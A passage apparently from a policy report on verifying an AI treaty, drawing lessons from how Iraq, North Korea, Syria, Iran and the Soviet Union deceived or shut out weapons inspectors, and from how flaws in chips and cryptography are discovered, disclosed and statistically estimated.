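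Baker thinks that preparation could reduce these difficulties to a level that states have managed before. Nearly all states have disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their missile bases were. Baker roughly calculates that inspecting data centres would cost about the same as, or less than, what states already accept for nuclear safeguards. But in Baker's plan, inspectors would check security mechanisms built into AI chips, and the plan assumes that researchers first make those mechanisms secure. Inspectors can count chips and examine cables without that research.

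## How inspection regimes have been deceived or shut out

Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1969 and accepted IAEA inspections. It spent much of the 1980s secretly trying to make uranium for bombs, while inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear research centre and reported nothing wrong. Most governments bound by the treaties in the last section wanted them to work. Iraq, North Korea and Syria signed agreements and broke them, and Iran has admitted inspectors or kept them out as its relations with the United States changed.

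### What inspectors could check in Iraq

The NPT requires every member without nuclear weapons to sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement covering all the nuclear material on its territory. The state declares its material and the facilities that hold it. Inspectors then count, weigh and sample the material, and use seals and cameras to watch it between visits. For each facility they calculate the "material unaccounted for":

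$$\text{MUF} = (\text{opening stock} + \text{arrivals}) - (\text{departures} + \text{closing stock}).$$

If a state secretly removes uranium from a declared store, the result should rise above zero. But if it mines or imports uranium without declaring it, that uranium appears in none of the four terms, so the result can stay at zero while the state makes a bomb.

Accounting has limits even for declared material. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded in *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995) that accounting could not reliably detect the loss of a bomb's worth of plutonium a year from a plant that reprocessed much more than 100 tonnes of spent fuel annually. Spent fuel is about 1% plutonium, so a plant that reprocesses 100 tonnes a year handles about a tonne of plutonium. A 1% measuring error would then be about 10 kilograms, more than the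 8 kilograms the IAEA counts as enough for one weapon.

Iraq evaded the accounts more simply, by working in buildings that inspectors could not enter. Its research centre at Tuwaitha, south of Baghdad, had hundreds of buildings, but inspectors had access to only four places: a research reactor, a tiny test reactor, a store of fresh fuel and a small pilot plant for making fuel. Rich Hooper, a former inspector interviewed by PNNL, recalls that every part of the weapons programme began at Tuwaitha. An AI treaty would repeat the mistake if it let inspectors into four halls of a large data centre and accepted the Prover's claims about the others without checking them.

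### The programme outside the accounts

After Israel bombed a French-built reactor at Tuwaitha in 1981, Iraq put most of its effort into enriching uranium, mainly with machines called calutrons. The United States had used them to make the Hiroshima bomb and then abandoned them, because they are slow and need huge amounts of electricity. A calutron sends electrically charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bends their path into a half-circle. The radius of the path depends on the square root of the atom's mass, so for the two main isotopes it differs by a factor of

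$$\sqrt{238/235} \approx 1.0064.$$

In Iraq's larger machines, which had a radius of about 1.2 metres, the two streams landed about 15 millimetres apart, and a separate pocket caught each one.

Iraq developed the method at Tuwaitha, built a plant for 70 of the larger machines at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, and began building a duplicate plant. Other teams worked on chemical enrichment and, with help from German engineers, on gas centrifuges, which separate the isotopes by spinning uranium gas at high speed. Some of the uranium came from an Iraqi phosphate works, so it had never entered the IAEA's accounts.

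David Kay, who led several of the inspections after the 1991 Gulf War, later estimated that Iraq's nuclear programme had cost about $10 billion and employed some 7,000 scientists and 20,000 other workers. The results were modest for that sum. Only eight of the large calutrons at Tarmiya had run by January 1991, and the calutron programme had produced little more than a kilogram of enriched uranium, on average far below weapons grade.

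In April 1991 the United Nations Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in Iraq. That June, after a defector had described Iraq's calutrons, which are machines for enriching uranium, a team tried to enter a military base near Fallujah. While guards held the team at the gate, trucks carrying large calutron parts drove out of another exit. The inspectors photographed the trucks, and Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Iraq admitted to the enrichment programme in July. In September another team found papers on the design of a nuclear weapon and refused to give them back, so Iraqi forces held the team in a Baghdad car park for four days.

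### Limits of the mandate and mistakes in using it

Most of Iraq's nuclear programme lay outside the inspectors' mandate. Governments had limited routine inspections to agreed points in declared facilities, and the IAEA's budget had not grown in real terms since 1985. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, member states had given the agency neither the political support nor the resources to search for hidden facilities. Those states' own intelligence services had not done much better. *Strengthening IAEA Safeguards*, a paper on the lessons of Iraq, notes that outsiders had suspected the Iraqi effort but "grossly underestimated" it.

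The IAEA also made mistakes within its mandate. Its agreements already allowed a "special inspection" of an undeclared site if it had reason to suspect nuclear work there and the state consented. Before 1991 the agency had never used this power to look for a hidden facility.

Iraq also broke the rules in buildings that inspectors did visit. It made undeclared fuel, put it in the inspected reactor and extracted a few grams of plutonium. A bomb needs kilograms, but safeguards were meant to catch this kind of misuse.

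Inspections were also too infrequent. Inspectors came about twice a year to check reactor fuel at Tuwaitha that contained enough highly enriched uranium for roughly one bomb. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq secretly began a crash programme to extract that uranium. Inspectors found all the fuel in place in November, and air raids stopped the programme two months later. More frequent visits would have reduced the danger at Tuwaitha, but would not have revealed the undeclared enrichment plant at Tarmiya.

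### How dust exposed North Korea's declaration

In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from spent fuel, in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors wiped surfaces at its Yongbyon nuclear centre, had laboratories analyse the dust, and found within months of their first visit that the declaration was false.

Reprocessing removes other elements from plutonium, including americium. After that, the isotope plutonium-241 slowly decays into new americium-241, with a half-life of 14.3 years. After $t$ years the ratio between them is approximately

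$$\frac{\text{americium-241}}{\text{plutonium-241}} = 2^{t/14.3} - 1.$$

One year after separation, plutonium contains about 5 atoms of americium for every 100 of plutonium-241, and after three years about 16. Plutonium separated in a single operation should all show the same age. The Yongbyon samples showed several ages, which indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

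The IAEA asked to inspect two sites where it thought North Korea had hidden waste from undeclared nuclear work. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the NPT. The IAEA reported North Korea to the Security Council, which called on the country to comply but imposed no sanctions. A 1994 deal with the United States froze activity at Yongbyon under IAEA monitoring until North Korea expelled the inspectors at the end of 2002. North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb in 2006.

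The inspectors did what national intelligence services could not have done alone. The Office of Technology Assessment points out that the United States would almost certainly not have been able to visit the buildings where the inspectors took the samples. But the case is only partly encouraging for AI, because a chip has no known equivalent of americium that would show when it ran a forbidden job. To expose a false account of past work, inspectors would probably need records made at the time.

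### The reactor at Al Kibar

Syria had declared few nuclear facilities beyond a tiny research reactor near Damascus. The IAEA inspected that reactor but did not know about the much larger one that Syria was building with North Korean help at Al Kibar, in the eastern province of Deir ez-Zor. The public learned of the site only after Israel bombed it in 2007, according to the Associated Press' *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026).

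Syria levelled the site Israel had bombed and allowed IAEA inspectors one visit, in June 2008. They found particles of processed uranium, which Syria said came from the bombs. Syria then refused to let them return, and the IAEA never requested a special inspection. In 2011 the agency concluded that the destroyed building had "very likely" been a reactor, and its governing board reported Syria to the Security Council, which took no action.

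The matter was still unresolved when rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. The new government gave the IAEA unrestricted access and, in July 2026, told the agency about another undeclared site. *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* (Liechtenstein, 2026) reports that inspectors had to "tear down walls" there to reach hidden uranium. *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran* (Murphy, 2026) reports that they found about 73 tonnes of uranium metal, 55 of them in fuel rods. Excavation at Al Kibar uncovered a cooling system of the kind a reactor needs. The IAEA also linked three other places to the project, including one associated with plans for reprocessing, the step that would have extracted plutonium for weapons.

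It therefore took inspectors almost nineteen years after the air strike to establish what Syria had built and where it kept the fuel, and they succeeded only because Syria's government had changed.

### Syria's chemical weapons

In August 2013 a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed an estimated 1,400 people. Under threat of American air strikes, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and declared weapons at 26 locations. *Syria Pursues Plan to Complete CW Elimination*, an article in Arms Control Today, reports that an international operation removed 1,308 tonnes of chemical agents, the vast majority of the arsenal.

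The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which conducts inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, soon found gaps in Syria's declaration. From 2014 it told governments that it could not confirm that the declaration was accurate and complete. Flatoff (2026) recounts in *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* that Syrian forces attacked the town of Khan Shaykhun with sarin in 2017, and that a chlorine attack struck Douma the following year. In 2021 the convention's members suspended Syria's voting rights.

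Since Assad's fall, the OPCW has received information about more than 100 other sites that may have been part of the programme. In May 2026 its inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets (Associated Press, 2026). Some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta, according to the United Nations' *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. Syria's representative told the Security Council that the new government had arranged 32 visits and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents.

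Russia, formerly Assad's main ally, called for a careful and depoliticised examination of the finds and said that the OPCW had long ago compromised itself. The new government has a motive to blame the old one, but inspectors saw the munitions themselves and had begun to doubt the declaration ten years before that government took power.

The convention's members restored Syria's voting rights in July 2026. By September the OPCW had confirmed the destruction of at least 42 bombs, the first such destruction since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026). But Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, told Arms Control Today that he did not expect a "100-percent accurate declaration", partly because Israeli air strikes had complicated the search. Israel had bombed suspected stocks after Assad's fall to keep them from extremists.

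Syria fooled inspectors far less thoroughly than Iraq had. They knew that Syria's declaration was incomplete but could not say what was missing or where it was. Assad also lost most of his arsenal as a result of the declaration, though Syria kept enough to go on killing people.

### Iran's uranium after the inspectors left

In July 2015 Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. It could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. Inspectors could follow the whole supply chain, from uranium mines to the workshops that made centrifuge parts, and instruments in the enrichment plant continuously measured the enrichment level. Iran also began applying the Additional Protocol, an agreement written after the Iraqi failure that gives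 the IAEA access to more places and information.

The IAEA repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping within the main limits, but in May 2018 the United States left the deal and restored its sanctions. Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019, and in February 2021 it stopped applying the protocol and ended the extra monitoring. Inspectors have not had access to the centrifuge workshops since then, so they do not know how many centrifuges Iran has.

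Inspectors could still measure uranium at Iran's declared plants. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60% on June 13, 2025. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kilograms of it. At 60%, the total would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235. The IAEA counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as enough for one weapon, so Iran could have made about ten weapons if it had enriched the material further.

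On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by failing for years to cooperate over undeclared material and activities at several sites. The same day, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on June 13, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day, and the United States joined on June 22. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Iran and the IAEA agreed on procedures for new inspections in September, but Iran cancelled the agreement in November.

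In early February 2026, satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of its most enriched uranium. The images could not show what the vehicles were carrying, and Iran did not let inspectors visit the site. On February 28, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. Since then, inspectors have entered only the Bushehr nuclear power station, which runs on low-enriched Russian fuel.

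The IAEA uses the term "continuity of knowledge" for an unbroken record of where material is, built from measurements, seals and cameras. It has lost that record for all the declared material at the bombed sites. If inspectors return, they will have to find and measure all of it again. If they find less than 440.9 kilograms, they may struggle to tell whether bombs destroyed the rest or Iran hid it.

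The IAEA does not know exactly where Iran's new enrichment plant is, or whether it contains uranium. It told its members on November 13, 2026, that it was "increasingly concerned" about the plant, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) reports that Iran says it cannot discuss monitoring while the American president threatens to bomb its nuclear facilities. Iran also worries about leaks, since the United States has offered up to $20 million for information on the programme. At an IAEA board meeting on November 19, four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026).

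Iran's fear that inspectors' findings would help an attacker choose targets is reasonable, but it doesn't fully explain the refusal. Iran has also kept inspectors out of nearly all of the thirteen declared facilities that escaped the strikes of June 2025. Nobody has shown publicly that Iran has moved the uranium to a weapons programme, but the IAEA can no longer rule it out. A state considering an AI treaty would notice that declaring a site did not protect it from attack, and might declare fewer data centres.

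### Four ways to defeat inspectors

The table sorts the cases by type of failure. Some governments appear more than once because they used several methods.

| Type of failure | Examples | What inspectors knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared site | Tarmiya in Iraq; Al Kibar in Syria; Natanz in Iran until an opposition group exposed it in 2002 | Little or nothing |
| False declaration | North Korea's plutonium in 1992; Syria's chemical weapons from 2013 | That the declaration was wrong, but not where the rest was |
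| Refused access | North Korea in 1993; Syria after June 2008; Iran since June 2025 | Which places they needed to see |
| Finding without consequences | North Korea in 1993 and 2003; Syria in 2011 | Enough to report a violation |

A government that refuses access warns its rivals, even if they can't tell what it is hiding. A false declaration gives inspectors claims to test, and more detail gives them more chances to find a contradiction. An undeclared site involves no refusal and no false figures to check, so it is the most dangerous of the three for a Verifier that mainly wants early warning.

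When inspectors find violations that go unpunished, the remedy has to be political. Each of the Security Council's five permanent members can veto sanctions, and a government allied with one of them may reasonably expect to escape punishment. The United States and China both have a veto, so the Council could not force either to obey an AI treaty.

### Inspections that nobody requests

The Chemical Weapons Convention allows any member to demand a "challenge inspection" of any place in another member's territory, including undeclared sites, and the accused state has no right to refuse. No member has requested one since the convention took effect in 1997, although the United States has publicly accused several others of violations. The IAEA has also rarely used its special inspections. Romania's new government invited one in 1992 to expose its communist predecessor's secret work, and North Korea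 refused the next one.

Governments have several reasons to hold back. An accuser may have to reveal how it obtained its information. If inspectors find nothing, the accuser is embarrassed, and the accused may demand an inspection in return. Delay makes it more likely that inspectors will find nothing. Under the convention, the accused state can keep inspectors out of the site for up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country. Inspectors can watch vehicles leaving in the meantime, which would help against someone removing tonnes of chemicals but much less at a data centre, where staff could delete the evidence in minutes.

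The threat of a challenge inspection may deter cheating even if no state ever requests one, as defenders argue, but states have left the power unused for so long that a potential cheat may not take the threat seriously. The INF treaty's yearly quotas made inspections routine, so a visit did not amount to an accusation, but governments would find a similar quota for unlisted sites much harder to accept.

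### Did inspection slow the cheats down?

Advocates of inspection reply that these regimes should be judged partly by how much harder they made cheating. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that safeguards could not stop a state from developing nuclear weapons, but made it much harder to use inspected facilities for that purpose without detection. Even a diversion that inspectors miss takes longer if the state has to remove the material in small amounts.

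Iraq gives this argument some support. It had a bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium at Tuwaitha throughout the 1980s, but left it alone because inspectors would have noticed the loss. Instead it spent years and billions of dollars on calutrons. It began its plan to seize the uranium only after invading Kuwait, when it had much less to lose from being caught. In North Korea, inspectors at Yongbyon verified an eight-year halt in plutonium production. Of the NPT members that the IAEA's board has found in breach of their safeguards agreements, only North Korea later built a bomb.

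Inspection accounts for only part of that record. Israel's 1981 raid also pushed Iraq away from reactors, and a war ended Iraq's enrichment programme. Israel's air force destroyed the Syrian reactor. North Korea used its years under inspection to seek a secret route to a bomb through uranium enrichment. Inspection probably gave other governments time to act in each case where it was present, but they still had to act, and they often did so by bombing.

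The delay might also be shorter for AI. Iraq's secret route was slow because the country had to master a difficult technology and build unfamiliar machines. A hidden data centre could run the same chips and software as a declared one, so most of the delay would come from obtaining thousands of chips not on the treaty's register.

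## Who discovers the failures

Outside researchers have found most of the known flaws in chips and cryptographic software, and they usually publish within months. Defectors and intelligence services have exposed most of the known secret weapons programmes, but the services may tell only a few governments. The delay in the table runs from when a flaw reached users, or a violation began, until somebody outside the group responsible had good evidence of it.

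| Case | Who found it | Delay in years | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing leak in Infineon chips | A private security laboratory | About 14 | Within months, after a warning to Infineon |
| Xbox One start-up flaw | An independent researcher | 12 | When the researcher presented it |
| Foreshadow attack on Intel's SGX | University researchers | 3 | Within months, after a warning to Intel |
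| Heartbleed | A Google employee and a Finnish company, separately | 2 | Within weeks |
| Juniper's altered constant | Juniper | 3 | When Juniper released a fix |
| Crypto AG's secret owners | Journalists with leaked histories | 50 | At once |
| Weaknesses disclosed in December 2026 | AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic | Probably decades | Only that they exist |
| Iraq's uranium enrichment | A defector, then inspectors | About 10 | Within months |
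| North Korea's false plutonium declaration | IAEA inspectors | Under 1 | Within about a year |
| Soviet biological weapons | A defector | 14 | More than two years later |
| Iraq's biological weapons | United Nations inspectors | 4 | Within months |
| Iran's plant at Natanz | Probably American intelligence | 1 or less | Some months later |

The flaw in Infineon's chips stayed hidden for as long as the Soviet Union's germ weapons, so the delays alone don't favour either technical safeguards or inspections. The bigger difference is in how widely the findings were shared. Anyone could read about Heartbleed and update their software, but for more than two years only a small group of officials knew what a defector had said about the Soviet programme.

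Inspectors have rarely found a hidden nuclear programme by themselves. *How Well Will the IAEA Be Able To Safeguard More Nuclear Materials* (Roberts, 2012) covers the four most prominent cases up to that time: Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Libya. The IAEA detected only North Korea's violations, with help from American satellite images, and Libya announced its own programme.

### Researchers who can buy the product

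Researchers can buy a chip to attack, open it, and buy another if they ruin the first. They don't need to suspect anyone of cheating to start. Breaking something that millions of people use can lead to a conference paper, a doctorate or a job, and some companies also pay rewards.

Most researchers then follow a procedure called coordinated disclosure. They privately send the manufacturer a description of the flaw, usually with a working demonstration, and agree on a publication date that gives the manufacturer time to prepare a fix. This is often about 90 days away for software and can be longer for processors. Once the paper is out, other specialists can repeat the attack and check whether the fix works.

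Without a deadline, a company could leave the flaw alone indefinitely, and somebody else might find it, as happened with Heartbleed.

This procedure assumes that the manufacturer wants to repair the flaw. Under a treaty, the manufacturer might belong to the Prover, which could use those 90 days to cheat. States could reduce that risk by setting up a joint office that sends every report to both governments at the same time.

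University researchers cannot buy a secret weapons plant and take it apart, as they can a chip. Breaking into one is a crime, and an employee who describes it may also be committing a crime. Under Russian law, people could be imprisoned for revealing details of classified programmes from before 1992, according to Zilinskas (2006), in *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program*. Governments do admit inspectors, but on the understanding that they will keep most of what they see confidential.

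Even a good scientist can reach the wrong conclusion without access to the site. In 1979 dozens of people died of anthrax in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, which had a military biological facility. The CIA asked the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson to review its evidence, most of which was second-hand. According to the National Security Archive, he doubted the emerging view that an accidental release had caused the deaths. In 1992 he was able to take a team to the city, and the team traced the outbreak to the facility.

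### Two defectors from the Soviet programme

The 1972 convention banning biological weapons created no inspectorate. The Soviet Union signed it and, at about the same time, began a much larger weapons programme based on genetic engineering. Part of the programme operated as Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to do civilian work on medicines and biotechnology. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989.

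British intelligence already believed the programme existed, but many academics didn't. Christopher Davis, one of the officials who debriefed Pasechnik, says in Frontline's *Dr. Christopher Davis* that the British knew "quite a lot of the bones" but lacked detail, especially about the weapons. Pasechnik described a huge network and showed that much of its work was strategic, meaning it could decide a whole war. Its scientists were trying to make plague resistant to antibiotics, for example.

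Pasechnik told Urban (1993), in *The Cold War's Deadliest Secret*, that he learned only after defecting that his work had violated a treaty. Biopreparat had about 25,000 employees in the 1980s, and Zilinskas reports that most of those assigned to weapons tasks did not know the ultimate purpose of their work. Any AI treaty that relies on whistleblowers could face the same problem, because an engineer can't report a forbidden training run without knowing the rules and that nobody has declared the run.

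Britain and the United States kept Pasechnik's account quiet and protested privately in Moscow on May 14, 1990. Internal Soviet papers published in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) show officials drafting the denials. That August the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, still told his American counterpart that the Soviet Union had no biological weapons.

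After long negotiations, a British and American team visited four institutes in January 1991. The hosts had cleaned the buildings and filled the schedule with speeches. At Obolensk, south of Moscow, Davis entered a steel chamber where the lights supposedly didn't work. When a colleague tried to hand him a torch, a Soviet official grabbed it. The inner door was badly dented. Davis suspected explosive tests, but the hosts said workmen had used a hammer because the door didn't fit. The visitors left more suspicious than before, but without proof that could have settled the matter in public.

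Kanatjan Alibekov, now Ken Alibek, defected to the United States in 1992. In *Testimony of Dr. Kenneth Alibek*, Alibek (1999) says he was responsible for about 32,000 employees and 40 facilities as Biopreparat's first deputy director, whereas Pasechnik had run one institute. President Boris Yeltsin had already admitted to the programme and banned it when Alibek defected, but Alibek's account helped convince the two governments that parts of it were continuing, and they challenged Russia again.

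The public learned all this slowly. Urban's article named Pasechnik in the British press for the first time, more than three years after his defection. *The Bioweaponeers* (Preston, 1998) reports that Alibek stayed unknown outside a small official circle until 1998. Neither man could give a complete picture. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) notes that even Biopreparat's managers lacked clearance to know about the highest-level decisions. The Ministry of Defence ran its own laboratories, and outsiders still know little about them.

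### What Hussein Kamel added in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) searched for Iraq's biological and chemical weapons and long-range missiles. Iraq said its biological work had been purely defensive and involved ten people. The inspectors didn't believe it, partly because Iraq could not account for much of the growth medium it had acquired, which is used to culture bacteria. They also suspected a plant called Al Hakam, which Iraq said made pesticide and a supplement for chicken feed. But a visit in February 1995 did not settle the question, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The inspections maze*.

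On July 1, 1995, inspectors got Iraq to admit that it had produced biological agents for war, though it denied having put them into weapons. Many accounts credit Hussein Kamel, President Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, with exposing the biological programme, but he fled to Jordan five weeks after this admission.

The defection did produce much more. The United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) reports that Iraq blamed Kamel for hiding information and invited the inspectors back. On August 17 it admitted filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents. Three days later an Iraqi general directed the inspectors to a farm, where a locked chicken house contained well over half a million pages of documents, mostly about nuclear work.

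The papers also exposed lies about VX, a nerve agent. Iraq had claimed that it made only laboratory quantities over 17 months. UNSCOM now concluded that Iraq had produced VX on an industrial scale in a programme that ran from 1985 to 1990.

Kamel had not yet spoken to the inspectors when Iraq made the August admissions and gave up the documents. UNSCOM's *Note for the File* records his interview in Amman on August 22. In much of it he confirmed facts that the interviewers supplied, such as the number of warheads. He denied the 1990 crash programme to build a bomb from reactor fuel, although the Iraqi government had just admitted it. The farm documents confirmed the programme, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *How Arms Sleuths Battle Iraqi Deceit*.

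Kamel gave some new information, including a claim that the Special Guards were hiding two missile launchers. He also said that Iraq had kept blueprints but destroyed the banned weapons. FAIR, an American media-criticism group, describes how the Clinton administration nevertheless used his story to argue that Iraq was still hiding weapons. American searchers found no stockpiles after the 2003 invasion, so Kamel was apparently right that the weapons had been destroyed.

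The defection mattered mostly because Iraq's leaders didn't know what Kamel would say. A Verifier could benefit in the same way from a senior defector with little new information, but it would still need documents to check the defector's story.

### Who found Natanz first

Iran began building an underground enrichment plant near Natanz in 2001. The National Council of Resistance of Iran (NCRI), an exiled opposition group, announced the plant's existence in August 2002. Standard accounts such as NTI's *Natanz Enrichment Complex* credit the group with exposing it.

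In *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (Arms Control Wonk, 2006), the arms-control scholar Jeffrey Lewis disputes the group's claim to the discovery. He relies on a December 2002 article by the journalist Mark Hibbs, which reported that American analysts had suspected an enrichment plant at Natanz for about a year, after studying satellite images and information about Iran's purchases. In mid-2002, before the NCRI's announcement, the United States gave the IAEA the site's exact coordinates. The NCRI then wrongly called Natanz a fuel production plant. Corey Hinderstein, of a private research institute in Washington, publicly identified it as a centrifuge plant that December, with the help of commercial satellite photographs.

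Accounts differ on who discovered Natanz. In 2007 John Negroponte, a former Director of National Intelligence, credited sources inside Iran who opposed the regime. Lewis (2007), in *NCRI Still Didn't Discover Natanz*, replies that Negroponte did not yet hold that post in 2002. The Christian Science Monitor's *Revelations from inside Iran* mentions a widespread belief that Israeli intelligence gave the NCRI its evidence. Lewis thinks somebody leaked the American findings.

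American intelligence probably knew before the NCRI went public. Intelligence officials have a motive to claim afterwards that they knew all along, but Hibbs wrote only four months after the announcement, and the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, confirmed when the briefing had taken place. It is still unclear where the NCRI got its information.

The group's main contribution was publicity, because the IAEA already had the plant's coordinates and had assigned a handful of staff to study satellite photographs. Iran acknowledged the plant in February 2003 and let inspectors in that month, according to Iran Watch. A State Department official quoted by Bellona believed that ElBaradei was trying to resolve the matter behind the scenes, which might have taken much longer without the announcement.

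Governments that keep their sources secret make their evidence easier to reject. Roberts describes how Iran dismissed intelligence documents about its weapons research in 2011, when one of its former nuclear officials called the controversy "100 percent political". Intel could not dismiss an attack on its processors this way, because other laboratories could buy the same processor and repeat the attack.

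### Who would test a treaty's own devices?

A purpose-built verification device would probably attract fewer outside testers than a commercial chip. A treaty might need only tens of thousands of the devices, none of them for sale. A graduate student could not easily get one, and would win less attention for breaking it than for breaking a processor used in every data centre. The device might then go years without a published break because hardly anyone had tried to break it.

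The governments would test the system themselves, and they have better laboratories than any university, but they have less incentive to disclose the flaws they find. An academic gets no credit for a flaw kept secret, while a state that keeps one secret may gain a way to cheat.

Advocates of such devices can reply that states could pay for the testing. Baker and colleagues recommend red teaming, in which experts attack a system as an adversary would, and suggest that companies or intelligence agencies could organise it, or that NIST could run a contest. They also call for open-source hardware designs that experts have thoroughly vetted. Paid testers could start before anyone relied on the device, with complete documentation and as many samples to destroy as they wanted.

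Paid and open review have a mixed record. Certifiers missed the flaw in Infineon's chips, and publishing OpenSSL's code did not prevent Heartbleed. A treaty could improve the odds of finding flaws by paying testers for each one, giving devices to universities in both countries and guaranteeing their right to publish. Designers could also use security components found in ordinary products, so that anyone attacking those products would be testing part of the treaty's device.

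Together these measures might replace most of the missing scrutiny of the design, though inspectors would still have to check individual devices for tampering.

### AI models as discoverers

AI could make up for a shortage of human testers, since AI systems have already found flaws in OpenSSL and HAWK that experts had missed. Two governments could each run their own models on an open design before every software update, so testing wouldn't depend on academic interest in the device. This would help much less with undeclared sites, because a model can examine code or satellite images but not the inside of a building that nobody has entered.

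The companies that own the models also control disclosure of the weaknesses found with them. A professor who breaks a chip normally wants to publish, whereas an AI company may tell its own government first and the public much later, if at all. OpenAI and Anthropic are withholding the details of the December weaknesses, which protects users who have not yet switched to other algorithms. That protection is probably temporary, because the two companies found the weaknesses separately and others may well find them too.

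A treaty could require each state to send the joint office any flaw that its companies' models find in the agreed equipment. Neither side could be sure the other had reported everything. A company could publish a hash of its written findings on the day it made them, and reveal the text later to prove when it had known. A rival could then measure the delay between finding the flaw and reporting it, but a company that meant to hide a flaw would not publish the hash.

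## What counts of known failures can and cannot show

Researchers have published at least a dozen ways to break processor enclaves, while Baker found no known major failure in the strongest arms-control systems. Enclaves may be weaker, but these counts don't show it, because anyone can buy a processor and attack it, while hardly anyone can search a foreign missile base.

The number of failures that the public knows about is

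$$\text{known failures} = \text{flaws} \times \text{share found} \times \text{share published}.$$

Suppose one system has 50 flaws and researchers find 40% of them, while a more obscure system has 200 flaws and researchers find 5%. If they publish everything, the first system has 20 known flaws and the second has 10. The second looks twice as good, although it has four times as many flaws. If the makers of both systems then fix every known flaw, 30 remain in the first and 190 in the second. If researchers keep half their findings about the second system secret, it will have only five known flaws and look even better.

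### Failures that never enter the record

A survey of deployed cryptography would leave out SIKE and HAWK, because researchers broke both before anyone depended on them. This hardly matters to someone choosing between established algorithms, but a state considering a new kind of zero-knowledge proof should count failed candidates too, because the proof it chooses might also be broken.

Treaties are selected in a similar way, because governments seldom sign an agreement that they think they can't verify. The 1963 test-ban treaty left out underground tests for this reason, so its record includes no missed underground tests. The INF treaty covered large objects, such as missiles 16 metres long. The good record of arms control therefore comes mostly from things that were fairly easy to check. Limits on AI training may be more like underground tests, which were hard to verify.

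Counts of known failures also omit secret breaks and undetected violations. Someone comparing suppliers of encryption machines in 1980 would have found little against Crypto AG, and the IAEA's record in Iraq looked clean in 1990. An inspection regime that can't detect violations will have no recorded failures until a defector or a war exposes them.

### Estimating what two teams missed

Two independent searches of the same system can give a rough idea of how much both have missed. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws, another finds 15, and five are on both lists. The second team has found five of the first team's 20, or a quarter. If it has also found a quarter of all the flaws, the total is

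$$\frac{20 \times 15}{5} = 60.$$

Together the teams know of 30 different flaws, so about 30 remain undiscovered. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake this way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

The method assumes that the teams work independently and that every flaw is equally easy to find, which is seldom true. A chip might have 40 easy flaws and 160 hard ones. If each of two teams finds half of the easy flaws and none of the hard ones, each will have 20, with about ten in common, and the method will give an estimate of 40 flaws in total. That estimate leaves out every hard flaw, and those are the ones a state laboratory would look for. Two AI models trained on similar data could likewise miss the same flaws. If teams divide the work between them, their lists overlap too little and the estimate is too high.

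Luck also affects the estimate when the overlap is small. If the teams in the first example had shared three flaws instead of five, the estimate would have been 100.

Rival states could also distort the estimate by withholding flaws. Suppose the second team belongs to a state that holds back seven flaws the other side hasn't found. It reports eight, five of them shared, and the estimated total drops to 32. The two sides have reported 23 different flaws, so only nine seem to remain unreported. An estimate from the complete findings would put that number at 37, including the seven held back.

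The same reasoning gives a rough idea of how many flaws ordinary software contains. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI's record in finding software flaws, cites an older estimate that other people rediscover about 5.7% of privately held flaws each year. If a year of searching finds 5.7% of all flaws, the total is more than 17 times a year's discoveries. This estimate of the total is probably too high, since people who hoard flaws prefer ones that others are unlikely to find.

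### When every check comes back clean

Inspectors who find no false records can still put an upper limit on the share that are likely to be false. If a fraction $p$ of a Prover's records are false and the Verifier checks $n$ records at random, the chance of finding no false ones is $(1-p)^n$. That chance drops to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. After 300 clean checks, the Verifier can therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of the records are false.

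This holds only if each check would catch a false record. If a check catches a violation with probability $c$, the limit becomes $3/(cn)$.

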